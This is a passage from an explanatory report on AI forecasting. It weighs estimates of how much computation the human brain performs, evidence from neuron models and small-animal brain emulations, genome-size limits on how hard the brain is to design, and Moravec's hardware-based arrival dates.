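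A small network trained directly on the recordings explained only 11% of the variation. The researchers had to build the large network first, use it to predict responses to 12 million images, train a smaller network on those predictions, and remove the parts that contributed little. So a model that takes little computation to run can take much more to find.

### Testing the inference

All these estimates fall as software becomes more efficient. When engineers find a way to label pictures just as well with a tenth of the computing, the estimate for the whole brain also falls by a factor of ten, although the brain has not changed. This is acceptable for estimating how much computing would be enough to reproduce the brain's abilities, but not for measuring how much computing the brain does.

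The choice of functions may cause a more serious error. A forecaster can only use a reference region whose function software already matches, and software probably matched those functions early because they suit computers. Arithmetic is the extreme example, and labelling pictures could be a milder one. The rest of the brain may therefore need more computing per gram than the reference region.

Drexler's two estimates offer a hint that whole-brain estimates rise as software masters harder functions. The one based on translation is ten times as high as the one based on speech recognition. Finding objects in pictures also takes far more computation than labelling the pictures. If estimates keep rising this way, the early ones were too low. A proper test would compare equally well-optimised programs, because improvements in efficiency could otherwise hide the rise.

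Selection affects estimates of design difficulty even more. The list includes only functions that engineers already know how to program. It therefore omits functions that computers are fast enough to perform but nobody knows how to program, and it can't show how common such functions are.

Defenders reply that an estimate can be wrong by a few powers of ten and still be useful. The intern who studied bees thought the gap of 1,000 supported the approach, because Carlsmith's own brain estimates are uncertain by about a factor of 100 in either direction. A much larger gap would have cast doubt on it. The argument is fair, because gaps can be vastly larger, as they are for arithmetic.

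A rough estimate can also settle some practical questions. Carlsmith's range from the visual cortex runs from a tenth of a V100 to most of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion and reaches 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the range is even roughly right, computers that existed in 2020 were already fast enough to run software as capable as a brain, and doing so would not take anything like a million Fugakus.

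The reply is much weaker when a forecaster compares two human abilities. Vision takes up about 27% of the cortex and the language network about 3.5%, so tissue size suggests that vision needs roughly eight times as much computing. If the estimate of computing per gram were wrong by a factor of 1,000 for both regions, the comparison wouldn't change. But if the errors for the two regions differ by a factor of ten, the order can reverse, and the estimates from speech, translation and sound already differ by more than that.

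## Whether complex neurons and circuits raise the estimate

The size comparisons so far have mostly set the complexity correction *q* to 1, which treats a gram of tissue or a neuron in one part of the brain as equivalent to one anywhere else. Some neuroscientists think a single neuron does far more than a unit in an artificial network. This is a reason to raise *q* only if the target tissue is more complex than the reference region. Neurons in the visual cortex presumably do complicated things too, and a program that matches the visual cortex has already matched the results of that complexity.

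The added complexity of neurons may not cancel when the reference region is the retina. Carlsmith notes that some prominent kinds of processing in dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives signals, don't happen there. Nothing cancels in the mechanistic method, which has no reference region. The forecaster adds up the operations needed to model each part of the brain, so if neurons do a thousand times as much computation as the model includes, the total could be a thousand times too low. The dispute over complex neurons is mostly about this method.

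### Adding up the operations

Carlsmith assumes that a process inside a cell affects performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. If so, a model can leave out most of a neuron's chemistry.

Carlsmith starts with the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes that reach the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every second. In the simplest model, each spike changes the next neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, which takes one addition. Real synapses sometimes fail to release their chemicals, and the channels they open take time to close. Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for that time course alone. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike more than covers this, so simulating the synapses takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

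This budget includes no computation for synapses when no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, and at 1,000 steps per second that would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith thinks efficient software and hardware could skip the idle synapses.

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so this might look like a minor cost. But a typical model checks every neuron 1,000 times per second or more, while a synapse receives a spike once per second at most. The two differences roughly cancel. Carlsmith compares three ways of modelling a neuron:

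| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the currents through the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |

He considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than the job requires and uses it as his upper figure.

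None of these models includes working dendrites. In a real neuron, inputs that arrive close together on one branch can strengthen each other, and a branch can produce spikes of its own. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, argued that the branching shape limits how much computation this can add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP, and a nonlinear step (such as comparing a sum with a threshold) takes 10. Without working branches, the neuron needs 1,000 additions and one nonlinear step, or 1,010 FLOP. If it has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. A branching tree can't have more nonlinear steps than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

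The argument is weaker than it looks because it compares models that process every input at every step, whereas Carlsmith's estimate includes compute only for the spikes that arrive. With 1,000 inputs, that might be one spike per millisecond. If 100 branches each need a nonlinear step every millisecond, the compute required could rise a hundredfold.

### Learning and other signals

Learning adds the computation needed to change the synapses. A common rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The standard way of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. A more elaborate model gives each synapse several interacting variables, so that new learning doesn't erase old learning, and might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Some other changes are too rare to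 matter much. In adult mice, for example, only 3–5% of the tiny spines on dendrites appear or disappear over two weeks.

Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, but calls this one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, pores that carry current through the membrane and far outnumber its synapses.

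Brain cells also communicate without ordinary synapses. Neurons release peptides that drift to whole groups of cells, though it may take about 400 spikes to release one packet. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons and probably process some information, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. Direct electrical junctions between neurons are harder to dismiss. They seem to be less common than chemical synapses, but a model might have to update them every millisecond, in which case they would need to be about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses to require less computation. Carlsmith adds nothing to the estimate for these junctions, mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor.

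His total is still 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The ranges for synapses, firing and learning are nearly identical, but this isn't independent confirmation, because he started with one FLOP per arriving spike and then looked at what an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover.

A newer estimate is near the top of his range. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million FLOP/s, using models that treat it either as a single point or as five compartments. At the same rate per neuron, 86 billion human neurons would need 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. They consider memory and the connections between processors a bigger obstacle to simulating mammal brains than arithmetic.

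### Reasons to go higher or lower

Several of Carlsmith's inputs could be too low. If neurons fire 10 times per second on average, the estimated computation for synapses rises at least tenfold. Some circuits also need very precise timing. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to differences of less than ten millionths of a second, and a model with steps that short would need a hundred times as many steps as a model with millisecond steps. More generally, brains may have evolved to use chemical processes that are easy for a cell to carry out but take a digital computer a great deal of computation to simulate.

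The estimate could also be too high because it models every neuron separately. In local networks of thousands of neurons, recordings suggest that most of the activity varies along only about ten dimensions. A program might be able to track those ten variables instead of the neurons. As the V100 example suggested, modelling parts one by one can be very wasteful. When programmers simulated an old microprocessor, the 6502, transistor by transistor, the simulation ran at a thousandth of the chip's original speed on a machine with a clock about 1,000 times as fast, making it about a million times less efficient than the chip.

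Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing, and he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. But he relied heavily on interviews with experts, and he warns that they may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

### A deep network for one neuron

In work first released in 2019 and published in a journal in 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to find out how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a single neuron. Nobody can record all the inputs to a living neuron, so they used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, with 1,278 synaptic inputs. They fed it random spikes and trained networks to predict, for each millisecond, the voltage of the cell body and whether the neuron would fire.

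According to Carlsmith's description of the 2020 version, ordinary networks didn't fit well, however deep or wide the researchers made them. A seven-layer network designed to process sequences over time did. It explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and scored 0.991 at telling moments with a spike from moments without one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The 2021 version reports that five to eight layers are needed.

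The researchers then removed the current through NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron. NMDA channels let in more current when the dendrite's voltage is already raised, and they act for a relatively long time, so neighbouring inputs can amplify each other. Without this current, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the neuron, so most of the difficulty came from this one type of receptor.

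Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Using one such network for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times the 10¹⁵ he thinks is probably enough. This treats every neuron as a large cortical one, but most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex lowers the figure to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

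Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, start their forecast from a similarly large estimate, that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. From this they estimate that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and they expect hardware to improve by no more than a factor of about 100 within 15 years. They give a 16% chance that by 2043 a system able to do most human work will run for less than $25 an hour, assuming that people have already worked out how to build it. This is the lowest of the ten probabilities they multiply to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

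If the brain's work takes only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the 100,000-fold disadvantage disappears, because each brain does at least 100,000 times less computing for the same cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think it 80% likely that such a system will need an amount of computing within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. But the bottom of that range is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ still falls below it.

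### Smaller models of the same neuron

Carlsmith treats Beniaguev's result as a hint of hidden complexity but not as strong evidence by itself, partly because a smaller network might do as well. Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper limit and released their data so that others could look for a better one.

In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues introduced a much smaller model, the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron. It keeps a set of internal values that fade at different speeds and uses a small network to update them as inputs arrive. It matches the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, compared with millions for the deep network. If it uses each parameter about once per millisecond, it needs around 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, a thousandth of what the deep network needs. Modeling 10¹¹ neurons this way would take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is still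 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range, but most of the original gap came from the type of network Beniaguev's team used.

Older models are simpler still. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, compared with 82% for a single layer. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted a simulated neuron's voltage with more than 90% accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying one nonlinear function to the sum. Neither score is directly comparable with Beniaguev's, since the simulated neurons, inputs and targets differ. All these models imitate detailed simulations rather than living neurons, so they would also miss anything important that the simulations leave out.

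### Whether a program has to copy the neuron at all

A more basic reply is that software can replicate a function without predicting exactly what any neuron will do. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do a supercomputer's work. Carlsmith argues that, similarly, a neuron that takes a deep network to predict can't necessarily do everything a deep network can. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this directly by teaching a living neuron a task their network could perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith says success at such tasks would be very strong evidence for complex neurons, but Christiano is very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

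Complicated biology sometimes carries out a simple operation. For example, a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to use processes in its dendrites and cell body to take logarithms, add and multiply. Simulating those processes would take many operations, but a program can do the arithmetic directly.

In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and neuron properties could produce almost the same rhythm. A replacement for the circuit would need to reproduce the rhythm, but not those details. But Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies the circuit, points out that the biological details also help it change smoothly from one mode of operation to another, which most computer models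 can't do.

The exact timing of each spike probably matters little in much of the brain, too. In one large simulation, changing a single spike out of millions completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Noise in real neurons shifts spikes all the time, yet people still think normally.

Dendrites may still matter. One study of living animals found that they produced spikes five to ten times as often as cell bodies did. Those spikes may take a lot of energy, and such an expensive process is unlikely to have evolved without some benefit. But software only has to match the result of any useful work the spikes do. The compute needed to predict a neuron's activity millisecond by millisecond is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed to replicate what the neuron does, and Beniaguev's experiment is a weak reason to raise the estimate by a factor of a million.

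### The worm

The nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons but has not been easy to copy, which suggests that size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. By 2025 biologists had about ten maps of its connections, from different worms.

Simulations still reproduce only a little of what the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals in the model travel only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm can't react to its surroundings. BAAIWorm, which came out in 2024, includes that feedback. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical much as a real one does, but its designers had to adjust the connections until the network's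 activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulation has no other behaviours, whereas real worms also learn, sleep and change their search strategy when food disappears.

An ordinary home computer can run these simulations, but researchers lack the data they need. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how each responds to its inputs. Researchers have directly measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's cells. As many as 40–50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age.

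Some signals don't follow the wiring. Researchers have identified 461 pairings between the worm's peptides and the receptors that detect them, and no simulation includes these. In another experiment, a team activated neurons and measured the effects on others across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring map predicted, partly because some travelled outside the synapses.

### The fruit fly

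Results from the fruit fly give more support to simple neuron models. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Simulations based on the map have correctly predicted how some neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a simulation of this kind to a virtual fly body, which walks, feeds and grooms itself. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains that the brain model includes only the connections between neurons, the number of synapses in each connection, whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and a simple rule for firing. Under this rule, a neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold.

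Carlsmith's range for neurons this simple is 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s each, so the firing calculations for the whole fly brain take about 10⁹ FLOP/s, a hundred-thousandth of what a V100 can do. Giving each neuron its own copy of Beniaguev's deep network would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the simple version really produces the fly's behaviour, that is good evidence that most of the extra detail is unnecessary.

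It is hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the simulated brain. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) reports that a separate model handles vision and feeds its results into the brain. A few neurons then control the body. Two types steer, another sets the forward speed and another extends the mouthparts to feed. The original scan covered only the brain, so Eon couldn't trace the neurons that move the legs and used movement patterns from the body model instead. The simulated connections never change, so the fly can't form long-term memories. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released the code for the brain, which came from earlier published work, but not the part that connects it to the body.

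A better map is now available. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that in September 2026, biologists and Google researchers announced a map of a male fly's brain with more than 300 million connections, compared with 50 million in Eon's model. It also covers part of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

People soon used the new map to make virtual flies that appeared to play video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title had trained on a single song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

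### What small brains mean for replication

These are mostly failures of emulation, and replicating what a small animal does can be much easier. A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had finished a wiring map of its brain. But a 2024 model called simZFish had already reproduced one of its abilities, holding its position in moving water by watching the scene around it. Each unit in the model's simplified network stands for a group of neurons. The model worked in a simulated fish with seven body segments and two cameras for eyes, and then in a physical robot. The designers didn't need to copy the brain, though they did use recordings from real fish to work out what types of neuron were involved.

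The worm would make an excellent reference region for replication, because biologists have identified every neuron and forecasters wouldn't have to guess what share of the tissue a function uses. But no program matches everything a worm does, so they can't scale up from it. Lack of effort may be part of the reason, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and an artificial worm has little practical use. However, researchers still don't know how the worm's 302 neurons produce its behaviour, even though they have had the wiring map for four decades and have more than enough computing power.

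## What the genome and repeated brain structure say about design difficulty

The worm's nervous system is tiny but hard to copy. Conversely, a very large structure can be easy to specify if it repeats one pattern. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of a hundred neurons or a hundred billion. If rules like this produce much of the human brain, its size is a poor guide to design difficulty. The human genome roughly limits how many such rules a person can inherit.

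### Comparing the genome with the wiring

The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. A list of them would have to identify the neuron each one leads to, which takes about 36 bits because there are 86 billion neurons. The list would therefore need at least 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, 600,000 times as many as the genome holds, even without recording the synapses' strengths.

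Published estimates of the gap are similar. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) found in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the genome falls short by a factor of 100,000 to a million for the cortex alone. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap at a factor of a million or more.

In an essay on which jobs AI will automate first, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made a simpler comparison. It put the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each, or 100 terabytes, and the genome at 400 MB. The genome figure is too low, since 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each come to 750 MB. Correcting it reduces the gap from 250,000-fold to about 130,000-fold, which doesn't affect the argument. Epoch AI also mentioned that a person's genome can be compressed to 4 MB because people share most of their DNA. But the 4 MB covers only how one person differs from others,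 and building a brain also requires the shared DNA.

The genome of a very small animal has room to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has a genome of about 200 million bits, and a table of the connections among its 302 neurons would take only about 90,000 bits. Moravec thought the same was true of insects, whose neurons seemed to him hardwired from birth. He estimated that a few hundred million bits were enough to specify the connections of 100,000 neurons. The fruit fly makes this doubtful. The map behind Eon's virtual fly has 50 million connections among 140,000 neurons, and listing them at 17 bits each would take 850 million bits.

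A genome can have room for a list of the brain's connections without containing one. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, points out in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026) that genetically identical flies differ in the wiring of their mushroom bodies, where they learn about smells.

Moravec concluded that the human brain consists largely of "regular structures" that learning trims into shape. He saw a parallel in robot programs. Engineers wrote every line when programs took up a few hundred thousand bytes, but once programs reached tens of millions of bytes, most of their content came from examples.

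Epoch AI similarly concluded that the genome has room for the brain's architecture, its learning rules and some basic instincts, and that experience has to supply the rest. On this view, evolution searched for a good way to design and train a brain, rather than training one the way engineers train a network. Ray Kurzweil applied the argument to design difficulty most directly. In 2010 he treated the genome as a compressed design for the brain and estimated that the design would come to about a million lines of code. Cotra's biological anchors framework uses the size of the genome as one basis for estimating training compute.

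### Why a short genome may not mean an easy design

The biologist PZ Myers replied to Kurzweil that the genome is not a compressed brain design, because it works only within a developing organism. Genes specify proteins, and what the proteins build depends on the cells around them. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* similarly calls genetic "encoding" a metaphor, because even a protein forms correctly only if the cell provides the right conditions. Anyone growing a simulated brain from DNA would also have to simulate those conditions, which could take far more code than the genome.

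This is a strong objection to Kurzweil's count of a million lines, but a weaker one to the claim that people don't inherit a list of 10¹⁴ connections, because nothing suggests that the rest of the egg cell contains such a list either.

A short design can also be hard to find. A random 20-character password takes up very little space but is practically impossible to guess. The human genome evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and we can't tell from its size how long engineers would need to find something that works as well.

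Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen objected in 2011 that the brain becomes harder to understand as scientists learn more about it, because they keep finding more detail to explain. Research on the worm fits his description. But an engineer may not need to explain most of that detail. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes argues that learning enough about the brain to build a similar AI is dramatically easier than understanding the brain completely. People who train an image classifier understand the fairly simple training procedure but usually have little idea what most units in the finished network do. This approach would work for the brain only if most of its abilities come from learning.

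The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who worked with Shuvaev, accepts that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections but thinks evolution encoded a lot of useful structure in it. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) summarises his 2019 argument that animals start life with strong built-in biases that guide what they learn. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) add that animals are born with most of the skills they need or can acquire them from little experience. For instance, a spider doesn't need thousands of examples to build a web, and newly hatched turtles head for the sea.

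If Zador is right, engineers may have to discover many well-chosen wiring rules as well as a good learning method. The disagreement depends partly on whether a small set of rules can produce a circuit that already has a skill.

### Compressing a network into a small "genome"

Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with artificial networks. A large network performed a task, and a much smaller one represented the genome. The small network calculated the strength of the connection between any two neurons in the large network from their labels.

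The researchers trained the large network briefly and then trained the small one to reproduce its connections. They used the small network to rebuild the large one, and repeated the cycle (500 times for reading handwritten digits). Finally, they tested the rebuilt network before training it further.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct with ordinary full training |
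|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. When the researchers shuffled the connections in the digit network, its score fell to that level, so the pattern of connections mattered. They got an even better result with a network of 3.3 million parameters that played the video game BeamRider. The network still performed almost perfectly after about 3,500-fold compression.

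A small set of rules can therefore produce a skilled network, as Zador's argument requires. This weakens Epoch AI's claim that the genome couldn't hold the brain's connection strengths "even in a highly distilled format". But the human cortex would need at least 100,000-fold compression, about 30 times the best compression achieved here. Larger networks might compress further, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each neuron's label. Nobody knows whether a brain's connections are regular enough to benefit from this.

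What the small networks captured sometimes didn't help with other tasks. A network built for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. The photograph network did better. Its compressed version had 92 times fewer parameters than the full version but was as useful a starting point for reading house numbers. It also began with a higher score on photographs than an untrained network, but then improved no faster.

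The researchers found these compact rules only by repeatedly training the large network, much as Cowley and colleagues needed a large model of V4 before they could find small ones.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that grows by repetition. The network takes in a stream of ones and zeros and outputs whether the last few digits add up to an odd or an even number. To remember one more digit, it adds a module with the same internal wiring as the others. With 80 neurons per module, each added module needs 6,400 connections from the one before.

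Training those connections directly meant training more parameters with every copy, but training a small network to generate the connections kept the number nearly constant, even as the task grew from 2 digits to 40. So a structure can become many times larger with almost no increase in the information needed to specify it. The task is unusually favourable, though, because each added digit repeats the same problem. In earlier work, a simpler design that reused identical connections between the modules failed even at this task.

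### Whether the cortex repeats one circuit

The cortex may be a repeated structure of this kind. According to the cortical uniformity hypothesis, every part of it runs roughly the same algorithm, and one area handles vision and another language mainly because they receive different signals. Byrnes strongly favours this view. He expects that a researcher who understood one area in detail would be well on the way to understanding all the others.

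One of his arguments is that most of the cortex has six layers, some older parts have three, and the tissue changes gradually from one form to the other. If the two forms ran unrelated algorithms, it is hard to see how the tissue in between could do anything useful. Nobody can change a program that sorts lists, in small steps, into one that solves logic puzzles and keep it useful at every stage. But gradually changing the settings of a single learning algorithm can easily produce a series of useful versions.

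AI gives the hypothesis some support, because the same type of network can learn to produce text, images or robot movements, depending on its training. The cases of EG and C1, the two people whose right hemispheres took over language, also give it some support. But the right hemisphere is close to a mirror image of the left, so these two cases don't show that any patch of cortex can learn any job.

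The human cortex became twice as large as the chimpanzee's in about 6 million years. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) think this happened so quickly because evolution made more copies of the same units and didn't need new kinds.

A good deal of evidence also counts against strict uniformity. V1 has more than six layers in primates, and its neurons are much more densely packed than those at the front of the brain. Byrnes himself cites a 2016 map with 180 distinct areas. Layer thickness and neuron shape vary, some types of neuron occur only in particular areas, and the areas connect to one another in a consistent pattern.

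Byrnes compares these differences to the settings and architecture of an artificial network, which engineers can vary without changing the learning algorithm. The comparison is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any difference between two areas could count as a setting. An engineer who has the right algorithm but still needs 180 sets of carefully chosen values also has a lot left to discover. Byrnes replies that engineers could copy many of the values from neuroscience. He also thinks some of them don't matter much, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

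The cerebellum may be even easier to specify. Byrnes thinks each of its granule cells connects at random to a few nearby inputs, so the genome wouldn't need to list those connections. If he is right, the cerebellum is among the simplest brain structures to describe, even though it has four-fifths of the brain's neurons. Some neuroscientists have proposed that the whole cerebellum performs one basic operation, but there is no consensus.

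### The small part with the most cell types

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, which makes up more than 90% of the volume, and a part that is innate. The learning part consists mainly of the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deep structure involved in choosing actions. He thinks this tissue produces nothing useful until it has learned something. The genome still provides its learning rules, settings and large-scale wiring.

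The innate part consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, sleep and body temperature. It works from birth, controls reflexes, and sends the learning part rewards and other signals that guide what it learns. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that handles each state's rules. Someone has to write each rule separately, and knowing one doesn't help much with writing the next.

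This division could reconcile Zador's examples of innate skill with the idea that experience supplies most of the brain's content. For example, a brainstem circuit can make a mouse run from a dark shape growing overhead, which may be a diving bird, without help from the cortex. Byrnes also cites researchers who argue that the human cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face or limbs at birth. But he warns that such evidence is hard to interpret, partly because a baby may start learning in the womb. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject the division, since they think the cortex itself contains specialised innate modules.

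Counting cell types is another test. If the innate part contains hundreds of separate mechanisms, it should need more kinds of neuron than a part that repeats a few circuits. A 2023 survey covered more than 3 million cell nuclei in about 100 tissue samples from three donated human brains. Researchers measured which genes were active in each nucleus and grouped similar nuclei together. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* lists 461 clusters, divided into 3,313 subclusters.

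Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cortex. Kimberly Siletti, one of the researchers, said the result surprised the team and "probably reflects how complex the brain stem is". *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in mice.

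Chen and Macosko, who also worked on that mouse study, explain the pattern with Byrnes's division. In their account, the learning part grows by adding copies of existing cell types, while the innate part grows by adding new types. Swallowing shows why the innate part might need so many types. A brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. Few of those details would help with another reflex.

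Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea and thank him for help with the writing, so their agreement is not independent support for his theory. The cell counts are better evidence because researchers collected them for other purposes. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account in Asterisk, still describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details".

The count of types may also exaggerate the difference. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, found that the many types in the hypothalamus and brainstem are more alike than the fewer types in the cortex and cerebellum. A single area of the cortex also contains more types than many brainstem nuclei, which are small clusters of neurons, so it may be more complicated than a single nucleus. However, neighboring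 areas of the cortex share most of their types, while neighboring nuclei often have their own.

The tissue outside the cortex and cerebellum makes up only a small part of the brain's mass, but it includes the regions with the most cell types. The functions of the brainstem, which is part of this tissue, would probably take little computing power to run, but working out hundreds of separate mechanisms could take a lot of research. A forecast based on size alone could therefore underestimate how hard these functions are to reproduce.

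Engineers may not need most of those mechanisms. Byrnes thinks a generally intelligent AI would need something like curiosity, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to human speech, but could do without hunger or a fear of spiders. Software doesn't need an equivalent of each cell type either. Moravec's simple edge-detecting programs did some of the work of the retina, which has dozens of neuron types.

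When two abilities depend on the cortex, as vision and language do, we may learn almost nothing about which is harder to design by comparing how much tissue each uses. If one learning algorithm produces both, engineers who have found it for vision have already done much of the design work for language. They would still need suitable data and enough computing power to train the language system.

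## From brain size to training cost and arrival dates

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into an arrival date, a forecaster must also estimate how fast computing gets cheaper and how much someone will pay for it. Moravec based his date on the cost of running a finished system. Cotra later used the cost of training one and arrived at a date about 25 years after his.

### Moravec's dates

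Moravec described his earlier forecasts in 2004. The last row of this table comes from his 1998 paper.

| Date of forecast | Operations per second for the brain | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, given an effort like that of the US weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
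| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |

When Moravec started, most AI researchers thought their computers were already fast enough. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In this report's terms, McCarthy thought the obstacle was design difficulty, while Moravec thought it was run compute.

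Between the mid-1980s and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate for the brain tenfold and cut the price he assumed for the machine to a tenth, yet his predicted arrival date hardly changed because the price of computing was falling faster. He reported in 1998 that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

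His hardware forecasts did well. By his own figures, the fastest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few trillion operations per second. This met his late-1970s forecast on time, even though nobody had made the special effort he assumed. In 2020 the V100 reached 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000, ten times the speed he had expected for that price. The consumer graphics card of 2022 reached 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Even if it cost $2,000, it provided more than six times as much computing per dollar as his 1998 forecast required. However, it reaches that speed only in the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use.

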